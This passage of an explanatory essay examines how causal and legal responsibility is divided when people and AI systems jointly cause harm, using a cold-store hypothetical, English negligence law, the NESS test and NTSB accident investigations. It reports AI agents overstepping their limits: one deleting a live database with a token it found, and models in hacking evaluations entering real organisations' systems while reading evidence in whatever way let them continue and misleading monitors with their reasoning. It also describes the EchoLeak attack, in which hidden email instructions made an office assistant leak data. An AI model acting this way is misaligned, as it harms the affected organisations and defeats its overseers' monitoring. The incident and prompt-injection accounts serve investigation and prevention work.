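# Assigning causal responsibility when humans and AI jointly produce a harm

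## What it means to ask for an AI's share of a harm

When a person and an AI system both contribute to a harm, someone, such as a judge, jury, insurance adjuster or accident investigator, usually has to decide how much of it to attribute to the AI. They do not all follow the same rules. Courts have long divided responsibility between two careless drivers, and insurers have long divided the damage from a single storm between wind and flood water. AI systems add a contributor that can act for hours unsupervised, that nobody can sue, and whose workings even its makers find hard to trace.

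An incident in April 2026 had the usual mixture of human and AI causes. A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out software work by itself, hit a credential problem while working at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. But somebody had left the token where the agent could read it, and somebody had chosen to store the backups close by.

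Two careful people could agree on all of those facts and still put different figures on the AI's share, because the phrase covers four questions:

1. Was the AI a *cause in fact*? That is, did it contribute to the harm as a matter of what happened, before anyone raises fault?
2. Was it a *legal cause*, meaning a cause in fact that courts treat as close enough to the harm for someone to answer for it?
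3. How large is its *causal share*, the part of the loss, in money or as a percentage, that one puts down to its contribution?
4. Which person or company pays?

### A door left ajar

Suppose a technician employed by a refrigerated warehouse leaves a door ajar one evening. By midnight, $200,000 of a customer's stock, stacked near the door, has spoiled. An AI agent built by another company controls the cooling and the alarms. It then dismisses a high temperature reading as a sensor fault and sends no alarm. By morning, another $800,000 of the customer's stock has spoiled, all of which an alarm at midnight would have saved.

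On these facts, cause in fact is easy to establish. The agent's failure did not contribute to the first $200,000 in losses, which had already occurred. It did contribute to the $800,000, since an alarm would have prevented that loss. The open door contributed to both losses.

Legal cause takes a further step. In England and Wales, as the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) sets out, a claimant in negligence must usually show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and also that it was reasonably foreseeable. The Commission, which reviews the law there and recommends reforms, tries this on a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can find out why. Perhaps the system took the child for rubbish. The makers would argue that they could not have foreseen it, but the argument is weaker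 than it looks, because a defendant need only have been able to foresee that kind of harm, and not the route by which it came about. A machine that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby. In the cold store the point is easier still, since spoiled stock is exactly what one expects from a silent alarm. (There could be a dispute about whether the agent's failure, coming second, lets the technician off. That turns on a separate body of rules about later acts.)

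The size of the share is harder to calculate. If the technician had shut the door, the customer would have lost nothing, so the open door made a difference of $1,000,000. If the agent had raised the alarm, the customer would have lost $200,000, so the agent's failure made a difference of $800,000. The two figures add up to $1,800,000, but the loss was only $1,000,000. Each figure correctly measures what one change would have saved, but they overlap, and we need a method other than subtraction to assign the overlap.

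### How causes combine

The overlap comes from the way the two contributions fit together. Joint causes do this in a few recurring patterns:

- Separate losses: a warehouse robot crushes one pallet and a forklift driver crushes another.
- Causes that were each necessary: prescribing software doubles a dose and a nurse gives it twice, when either mistake alone would have left the patient unharmed.
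- Causes that were each sufficient: an AI agent deletes a database at the very moment an engineer wipes the disk that holds it.
- A failure to catch someone else's error: a clerk adds a zero to a payment and the checking software lets it through.

When losses are separate, each is assigned to whatever produced it, and the only difficulty is finding out which cause produced which loss. In the overdose case, removing either mistake would have prevented the whole injury, so each mistake caused all of it. Such a loss is *indivisible*, meaning that nobody can separate it into parts that each came from one cause. In the deleted database case, removing either act alone would have changed nothing, so the plain but-for test would clear both the agent and the engineer. That can't be right, and lawyers and philosophers have a more elaborate test, the NESS test, for such cases.

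A missed error is a special case of harm with two necessary causes, here the clerk's extra zero and the checker's failure to catch it. The zero would have done the same damage with no checker at all, whereas the checker's lapse does damage only when someone else has already made a mistake. That may suggest the lapse is the lesser cause, but the clerk can reply that the software was there precisely because clerks make mistakes. Much human oversight of AI has the same structure, except that the AI makes the error and the human is the checker. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, give the example of a clinician who is the last safeguard on a system's treatment advice and carries out a wrong recommendation.

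The cold store case combines two of these patterns. The first $200,000 is a separate loss, caused by the open door alone. The remaining $800,000 is an indivisible loss that resulted from a missed error.

Some harms fit none of the four. Several parties may each add a little to one injury, with no single contribution necessary or sufficient. English courts can then accept proof that a party "materially contributed" to the damage. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, added this approach to its July 2026 statement on AI harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could not use it in AI cases.

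### Who answers for the machine

Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a person, so any share the cold-store agent has must fall to somebody else. The usual candidates are the *developer*, which builds the system, the *deployer*, which puts it to use, and the user. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) illustrates the three roles with an aircraft, which Boeing builds, an airline deploys and a passenger uses. One firm can have more than one role. The store deploys the agent and is also a user, because its staff work alongside it. There may also be more firms than roles. The Law Commission describes a chain of steps, each possibly carried out by a different company: collecting training data, building a general model, adapting it to a task, testing it and monitoring it in service.

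The law treats payment for an AI's share of a harm differently from payment for a person's. An employer is *vicariously liable* for an employee's wrong, so it pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. The store would therefore normally pay for the technician's wrong. It would not be vicariously liable for the agent, at least in English law. Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on the taskforce's statement, explains in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which someone else is liable. The customer has to show that a person's wrong led to the missed alarm, for example that the store relied on the agent carelessly or the developer designed it carelessly.

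If a night watchman had ignored the same sensor, the causal account would barely change. His employer would automatically be liable for his carelessness. With the agent, the customer has to prove something more about the store or the developer to recover for the same lost stock.

There are ways around this. Some duties are *non-delegable*, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's view that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done through an AI system, even if they were not negligent in allowing its use. Contracts can also move the money again, for instance between the store and the developer. The developer's liability depends on what it built. Whittaker says a company that makes an application for one narrow purpose is likely to be liable for carelessness, while the company behind a general-purpose model mostly is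 not, if the use that went wrong was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A firm that sells agents for running cold stores is clearly the first kind of company.

Courts and officials have so far tended to reject the claim that the machine did it. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also declines to treat AI agents as independent actors.

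Delaware may become an exception. In July 2026, its secretary of state and the head of an AI company proposed a new kind of legal entity that an AI agent would run day to day. It could own property and be sued in its own name (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The state was still considering the law in mid-November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Even if the law passes, an entity that can be sued may not be able to pay. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that such entities cost almost nothing to create, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An owner could spread its business over many of them, each with very little money, and leave victims to collect from whichever one did the harm.

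An AI's "share" of a harm is best read as shorthand for a stretch of the causal chain, which one then has to trace back to people. One might object that the idea of a share is confused. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that AI systems mediate harm rather than inflict it, and that the real difficulty is that the human conduct behind the harm is spread over many people. This seems right as an account of who should pay, but it leaves the causal question open. To say whether the developer's design choices cost the customer $800,000, one still has to know whether the agent's silence did.

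### Causing a harm and being to blame for it

The word "responsible" adds to the difficulty because it has several senses. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separate four. *Causal responsibility* means only that something was a cause, not necessarily the main one. *Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. *Legal liability* means that someone can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. *Moral responsibility* has two layers. The first is that the act was a person's own, done voluntarily and with foreseeable results. The second is that the person may also deserve blame for falling short of a standard of care or respect. On this scheme, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot have duties, be legally liable or deserve blame.

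| | Causal | Role | Legal liability | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | For the whole $1,000,000 | Tasks and duties | Possible, though the store would normally pay | Possible |
| AI agent | For the $800,000 | Tasks only | None | None |
| Store | Through its technician, and through its use of the agent | Duties to its customer | Likely, for the technician's lapse at least | Possible |
| Developer | If its design led to the missed alarm | A duty of care, if a court finds one | Only if it broke that duty | Possible |

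Being a cause of a harm is necessary but not sufficient for liability or moral responsibility. People who forget that it is not sufficient tend to treat any finding of cause as an accusation. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England advises people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame.

A party's causal share, fault and blame can therefore differ widely. Anyone might leave a door ajar at the end of a shift, yet that slip was a cause of the whole million. If the developer tested its agent as thoroughly as anyone could ask, the agent has a large causal share but nobody is at fault for its part. People may also blame whoever was closest to the harm. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. She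 had been negligent, as Porter and colleagues accept, but they object that the others escaped liability. Researchers call a person in her position a *liability sink*, or a *moral crumple zone* when the person absorbs blame.

Payment can also be based on grounds other than fault. Custers and colleagues distinguish three grounds: who was at fault, who could have prevented the harm, and who benefits from the activity. In the cold store, the technician is the first candidate to pay on the basis of fault. The developer is the candidate on the basis of prevention, because it could have made the agent raise an alarm whenever it discounted a sensor. The store is the candidate on the basis of benefit, if it installed the agent to save on night staff. None of these grounds changes what caused the harm, so even if a rule used one of them to decide who pays, the causal share would still have to be worked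 out separately.

The answer matters to different people for different reasons. A claimant needs it to know whom to sue. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that US law covers agents that go rogue. An insurer needs it to price policies and settle claims, and the Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can stop firms from getting cover at all. A developer needs it to judge its own exposure. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without that input. An accident investigator may not care who pays, but still has to tell the store what to fix. A spring on the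 door would have saved the customer $1,000,000, and an agent that reported its doubts about the sensor would have saved $800,000.

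## Reconstructing what happened: methods from accident investigation

Before anyone can say how much of the $800,000 loss the cold-store agent caused, they have to know what the agent and the technician each did that night, and in what order. Accident investigators have long reconstructed such sequences for failures that involve both people and machines, mostly in transport. They put every human and machine action on a single timeline. Then they work out what information was available to each party at each moment, and which safeguards should have stopped the accident but didn't.

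Investigators use traditional evidence, such as witness accounts, video and phone records. When an AI agent is involved, they also use its prompts (the written instructions people gave it) and logs of what it received, wrote and did. Any of these can mislead, so investigators check them against one another.

### How the NTSB reaches a probable cause

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates air, marine, road, rail and pipeline accidents. Its specialist groups first collect the facts and write them up separately from the final report. For example, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, one group wrote the 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report* on the car's driving system. The Board then rules out factors that played no part, draws findings from the rest, and states a *probable cause* followed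 by *contributing factors*. It also makes recommendations to those who could prevent a similar accident.

The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came 20 months after the crash. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The investigators matched the system's data with video of the operator:

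| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
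| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer around her; holds off braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and each time it reclassified her it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. By the time it predicted a collision, avoiding one would have taken harder braking than Uber's design allowed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the design also delayed braking for one second to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over. If the permitted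 braking still could not prevent a crash after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

The operator told investigators she had been monitoring the tablet that showed what the driving system was doing. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she also said that neither of her phones was in use until she called 911. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Records police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

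Video can mislead as well. Herzberg appears on the forward-facing camera only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see far better than the footage suggests. In a police test there, an officer driving slowly could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

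Uber had removed some of the safeguards that might have caught the error. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video. It also trained them to expect jaywalkers, although its software was not designed to account for jaywalkers on those roads.

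The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of operators, and no adequate answer to *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The Board traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board ruled out the operator's training, fatigue or intoxication, and the car's mechanical condition as factors.

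The Board did not list the driving system as a separate cause in that statement. It found that the system could not classify Herzberg or predict her path, but treated this as a risk that Uber should have managed, because experimental systems are expected to fail.

The list of causes rests on evidence, but their order is partly a matter of judgement. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and reported that people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures. Uber left one person alone with such a system and hardly ever checked on her. Someone could accept every finding and still name that decision by Uber as the probable cause, with the operator's phone use as a contributing factor.

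### When a driver's account meets the car's data

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, went through the front wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Avila's family sued the driver and Tesla within a week.

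The NTSB's preliminary report, published in July, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the driving system, and that the car had reached more than 70 mph, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) took these findings to suggest that the driving system did not cause the crash.

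That conclusion is probably right about who was accelerating, but the finding does not show that the driver lied. A driver can only override a system that is on, so both accounts may be true. The pedal data also do not show why he pressed the accelerator. He might have mistaken it for the brake. They also do not settle the family's claim that the design was defective. As Stan notes, that claim rests on the same argument as the $243 million Benavides verdict in Florida. A preliminary report also gives facts without a probable cause.

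### CAST: why each controller acted as it did

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson sets out CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method that focuses on why an accident happened. It treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of events that ends in somebody's mistake. A *controller* is anyone or anything that acts on a process and gets information back about it, such as a technician, a piece of software, a manager or a regulator. Each controller acts on a picture of the process that can be wrong.

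In the cold store, the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. State the hazard for the system as a whole. MIT OpenCourseWare's instructions for a student exercise warn against defining it as the behaviour of one component, such as the software or the pilots. Here the hazard is that stock warms up and nobody acts. "The agent ignored a sensor" would be too narrow.
2. Draw the control structure. The technician controls the door, and the agent controls the cooling and the alarms. The store's managers control both through instructions and staffing. The developer controls the agent through its design and updates, and finds out how it performs from whatever the store reports.
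3. Take each controller in turn. Ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action made sense given that information.
4. Look for weaknesses between controllers. The managers may have relied on the agent to notice an open door, while the developer relied on night staff to notice the agent's mistakes.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

The third step takes the most work. Suppose the sensor had given two false readings that month, and the agent had no way of knowing that the door was open. Treating a high reading as a fault would then be a reasonable guess from poor information, and the first fix would be to install a door sensor. If the agent did have data showing that the door was open, the problem is more likely to be in how it used the data, which the developer would need to correct.

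Asking the same questions about the Tempe crash makes the operator's behaviour easier to understand without excusing it. She had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber's managers had video of operators but seldom used it. Each time the driving system reclassified Herzberg, it lost its record of her movement. An investigator using CAST would not rank any of these factors above the others.

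This makes CAST good at finding things to fix, but less useful for deciding how much each party should pay. In a paper on the accident model behind the method, Leveson argues that the most effective models go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. But the analysis has no natural stopping point. An investigator can always ask why the managers hired so few night staff, and then why the owners set that budget.

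### When the controller is a language model

In Tempe, investigators could tell from the driving system's data how it had represented the road. A language model's representation of its situation is harder to recover. Investigators can start with its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while it works, but that text may not match what caused its behaviour.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

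The human errors came first. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in bounds. The cyber safeguards that ship with released models were off, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

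In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic assumed they believed it. By September it had withdrawn this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements.

Two of its experiments on the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, show why. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had seen during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the incident. In the other, researchers edited the transcript and reran the model from the point of the edit. Adding hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to write that they might be, but didn't make it stop. Stating outright that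 the target was live on the public internet did keep it from continuing by the same route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued the task recklessly and reasoned with bias, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The mix of these faults varied. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its surroundings were real, but in most re-runs it kept going.

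These findings call for caution because edited transcripts cannot perfectly reproduce the original tests, and the models' answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording. Some of the evidence came from inside the models and is even harder to interpret. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. Like the company, I would give most weight to the comparisons between conditions, because they depend less on trusting what the model says.

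The misconfiguration and the models' conduct were probably both necessary for the incidents. Isolating the test would have prevented them, and so would a model that stopped when the evidence pointed to real systems. The chain of thought can mislead automated monitors as well as the model's makers. New monitors that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 transcript missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

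### Records for incidents with AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt the methods that aviation investigators use for human error. They sort the possible causes into three groups:

- *System factors* come from how people built the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions in its system prompt, and the *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools.
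- *Contextual factors* come from the particular job: an unclear task, a broken or overly powerful tool, or false or malicious information.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the causes closest to the harm. In the cold store, the agent might have overlooked the reading, mistaken it for a fault, recognised the danger but decided not to wake anyone, or tried to send an alarm and got the command wrong. In each case, an outside observer would see only that no alarm went out. On the facts given, the agent misunderstood the reading, but only its records could establish that.

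Ezell and colleagues ask for three types of record. *Activity logs* cover all timestamped inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffolding, including prompts, outside information, reasoning and actions. *System documentation and access* covers the exact version, its settings and a log of changes. In serious cases, it also includes access to the model itself so that investigators can re-run the incident. *Tool information* covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and any errors.

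The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Outsiders can't tell whether the assistant failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway, because the logs and reasoning that might show which happened are not public. The two failures would need different fixes.

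Keeping all logs forever is unrealistic because they cost money to store and contain private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing full logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins, with longer storage for risky uses. They note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Companies may also worry that detailed records will be used against them, and Ezell and colleagues say that unclear liability law discourages thorough reporting.

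### Why there are no percentages

None of these methods produces a figure for the AI's share, partly because investigators use them to prevent accidents. Under federal regulations, NTSB investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and the NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame. In a letter sent with its Tempe recommendations, the NTSB (2019) says they are designed to prevent accidents and save lives. To recommend a change, an investigator needs to know whether it would help, and a percentage adds little to that. A company that learned it was "only 10%" responsible might also feel free not to change its own part.

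The Tempe evidence also shows why the arithmetic would not work. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its factory braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated a later version of its own software and reported that it would have braked in time. Both companies had an interest in their results, and Volvo's model assumed perfect sensors. But if all three claims are even roughly right, any one change could have saved her life. As in the cold store, the effects overlap, and an investigator who wants to prevent the next crash does not need to divide them.

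Courts do need to divide responsibility, but US law limits their use of accident investigators' reports. The NTSB notes at the front of its report that a federal statute bars the use of any part of an NTSB report about an accident in a civil suit for damages arising from it. The bar doesn't cover the underlying evidence. In the Katy suit, Tesla could not use the NTSB's finding about the accelerator as evidence, and would have to prove the same fact another way, for example with the car's data and an expert witness.

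A probable cause would be hard for a jury to use anyway, because the Board does not consider whether Uber owed Herzberg a duty of care or whether Uber's conduct was a legal cause of her death. The Board also investigates only transport accidents, so an insurance adjuster or an expert working for one side is more likely to investigate spoiled goods in a warehouse.

### What the cold-store investigator needs

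| Record | Likely holder | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Door sensor data, camera footage, staff entry records, the technician's account | Store | When the door opened, and who left it ajar |
| Raw readings from every temperature sensor, and cooling data | Store | How the room warmed up, and whether other sensors agreed |
| Sensor repairs and earlier false readings | Store or maintenance firm | Whether a fault was a plausible explanation |
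| The agent's prompts, inputs, reasoning and actions | Developer or store | Whether the reading reached the agent, and what it did next |
| Alarm system logs and phone records | Store or alarm provider | Whether the agent tried to send an alarm that failed to arrive |
| The agent's version, settings and recent changes | Developer | Whether an update introduced the problem, and how to re-run the night |
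| Contracts, instructions and risk assessments | Store and developer | What each expected the agent and the staff to do |
| Stock locations, inspections and invoices | Store and customer | Which stock had spoiled by midnight, and what it was worth |
| On-call rota and past response times | Store | Whether anyone would have answered a midnight alarm in time |

The investigator needs to check the clocks first. If the door sensor runs 20 minutes fast, losses may be placed on the wrong side of midnight, which separates the $200,000 from the $800,000. The agent's logs are the most urgent records to collect, because the developer may delete them on schedule. The store should ask for them on the first morning, to avoid a dispute over who bears the burden of proof if they go missing.

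The rota is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with AI, but an alarm only saves stock if someone gets up and closes the door.

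## Testing whether the AI's conduct made a difference

Once investigators know who did what and when, they can apply the *but-for test* to each contribution, which counts it as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes this as the determinative test for factual causation in English law, including in cases about AI. People with no legal training seem to reason in a similar way. Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* reports that psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg's model of how people imagine alternatives can predict how likely they are to hold a billiard ball or a computer game character responsible for an outcome.

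The open door was necessary for the whole $1,000,000 loss in the cold store, but the missing alarm was necessary for only $800,000 of it, because the other $200,000 of stock had already spoiled by midnight.

Courts make the same distinction between losses before a failure and losses after it. In *Davies v Bridgend* (2024), Japanese knotweed had spread from a council's land to a neighbouring property. The council breached its duty from 2013 to 2018, but the property had lost value before then. According to LawTeacher's *Case Summaries*, the UK Supreme Court applied the but-for test and awarded the owner nothing.

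A serious failure can also make no difference. Stewarts' *Causation* (2021) gives the example of *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, in which a hospital negligently sent home a man with stomach pains who died of arsenic poisoning later that day. His widow's claim failed because he would have died even with prompt treatment. Likewise, if the on-call rota showed that nobody could have reached the cold store before morning, the agent's silence would have made no difference to the customer's loss, however badly the agent had misread the sensor.

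### Two causes that were each enough

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. If an AI agent deletes a database at the same moment that an engineer wipes the disk, neither counts as a cause of the loss under the test, even though together they destroyed the data.

The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a way around this in 1985, developing an idea from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his *NESS test*, a cause is a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et. Let A be the set of all the conditions that actually held. A condition c in A was a cause of a harm h if there is a set S for which all of these are true:

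1. S contains c, and everything in S is also in A.
2. S is sufficient for h.
3. S without c is not sufficient for h.

"Sufficient" here means that the conditions in S would bring the harm about, given how the world works. Being able to deduce the harm from those conditions is not enough, because we can deduce a fire from smoke even though the smoke did not cause the fire.

For the database, let S contain the agent's command, the agent's permission to delete, the presence of the database on the disk and the absence of any backup. Those conditions together are enough to lose the data, but without the command they are not, so the command was a cause. This reasoning leaves the engineer's act out of S, which the but-for test does not allow. A second set, built around the engineer's act, shows that it was also a cause.

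Anything that passes the but-for test also passes this one, because S can be the whole of A. The two tests therefore agree about the cold store. The open door and the missing alarm were both necessary parts of a set that was sufficient for the $800,000 loss. The missing alarm was not a necessary part of any set that was sufficient for the first $200,000.

The NESS test also handles timing well. Suppose the engineer had wiped the disk an hour before the agent's command. The set of conditions containing that command would be sufficient for the loss only if the database still existed when the command ran. It did not, so only the engineer caused the loss. Under the but-for test, the engineer could still argue that the agent would have destroyed the data anyway.

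The NESS test requires already knowing which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes. That is easy enough for disks and deletion commands, but much harder for the agent's decisions, because nobody can list the inputs that guarantee a given output from a language model. The test therefore works best for tracing what followed from the agent's conduct.

### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose the store's alarm is a siren that wakes a caretaker, and the agent has to send a signal to set it off. Besides leaving the door ajar, the technician muted the siren that afternoon. At midnight the agent dismisses the reading and sends no signal.

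This is a *double omission*. If the agent had sent the signal, the siren would have stayed silent. If the technician had left the siren on, no signal would have reached it. Each failure can be excused by pointing to the other, so the but-for test clears both of them. (The technician still has the open door to answer for.)

Read literally, the NESS test counts both failures as causes, because an open door with no signal was enough to spoil the stock, and so was an open door with a muted siren. Wright resisted this result in the standard example, in which a car has defective brakes and its driver never presses the pedal. He held that the driver's failure caused the crash and *pre-empted* the defect, since brakes cannot fail if nobody presses them. Pre-empting means producing the harm before the other factor can play any part. By the same reasoning, the agent alone caused the $800,000 loss,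 since there was no signal for the muted siren to block.

His critics can reverse the argument. The technician muted the siren hours before the agent had anything to report, so by midnight a signal would have been useless. It is hard to say which fact would decide between the two arguments, because neither the missing signal nor the silent siren physically reached the stock first. One response is to treat both failures as causes. Another is to accept that causation does not settle the matter here and let courts choose on policy grounds.

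Treating both failures as causes seems better, at least for deciding whose conduct to examine further. Otherwise the developer's exposure would depend on where in the chain its product happened to be. Treating both as causes also fits an engineer's recommendation to fix both, because fixing only one would not have prevented the harm.

The same pattern is probably common where people supervise AI. Suppose a bank's software fails to flag a fraudulent payment, and the employee who should review the flags stopped opening them weeks ago. The developer and the bank can each truthfully say that the payment would have gone through even without its own failure.

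### The UK statement and material contribution

For some combined causes, English courts use a looser test than NESS, called *material contribution to damage*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied it to AI in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and published on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The Statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales.

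The Statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that the Statement itself warns against relying on it in any particular circumstances. But judges may well follow it. According to Whittaker, who sat on the expert group, courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. He also notes that the discussion of material contribution was added after the consultation draft. The Taskforce expects the ordinary but-for test to work in most AI cases.

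The principle goes back to *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). Davison (2026) sets out the facts in *Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. A foundry worker developed a lung disease from silica dust. Some came from a pneumatic hammer, and his employer could not have prevented it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction system the employer had negligently allowed to clog. The worker won because the grinders' share of the dust was "not negligible". The Court of Appeal later approved the same approach for a patient whose cardiac arrest followed both poor care and an illness that was nobody's fault. Medical science could not show that she would probably have escaped the injury with proper care, only that the poor care had contributed more than negligibly.

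Both Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve report that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed material contribution as a more general principle, though neither names the decision. (The Court had also declined to insist on the but-for test in *FCA v Arch*, a 2021 insurance case.)

The principle still has limits. LexisNexis reports a 2025 Court of Appeal decision under which judges should first try to settle a case on the but-for test, and turn to material contribution only if that test cannot decide it for either side. A claimant must also show a contribution to the harm itself, not just an increased risk of it. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* reports that 23 claims over residents of care and nursing homes who died in the first wave of Covid-19 failed on causation. The families argued that unsafe admissions had added to the virus in the air, but their own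 barrister accepted that there was no scientific way to tell which particles had infected anyone.

### Two waste plants on one river

The Taskforce illustrates material contribution with two waste plants, one run entirely by people and the other using an AI system. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe the example, both plants negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold.

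Whether the example needs a special rule depends on the quantities. Suppose the river already carries 20 units of pollution and its fish die above 100:

| Discharges | Pollution with one plant fewer | Total pollution | But-for test | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plants, 50 units each | 70 | 120 | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Two plants, 90 units each | 110 | 200 | Neither is a cause | Both are causes |
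| Three plants, 45 units each | 110 | 155 | None is a cause | All three are causes |

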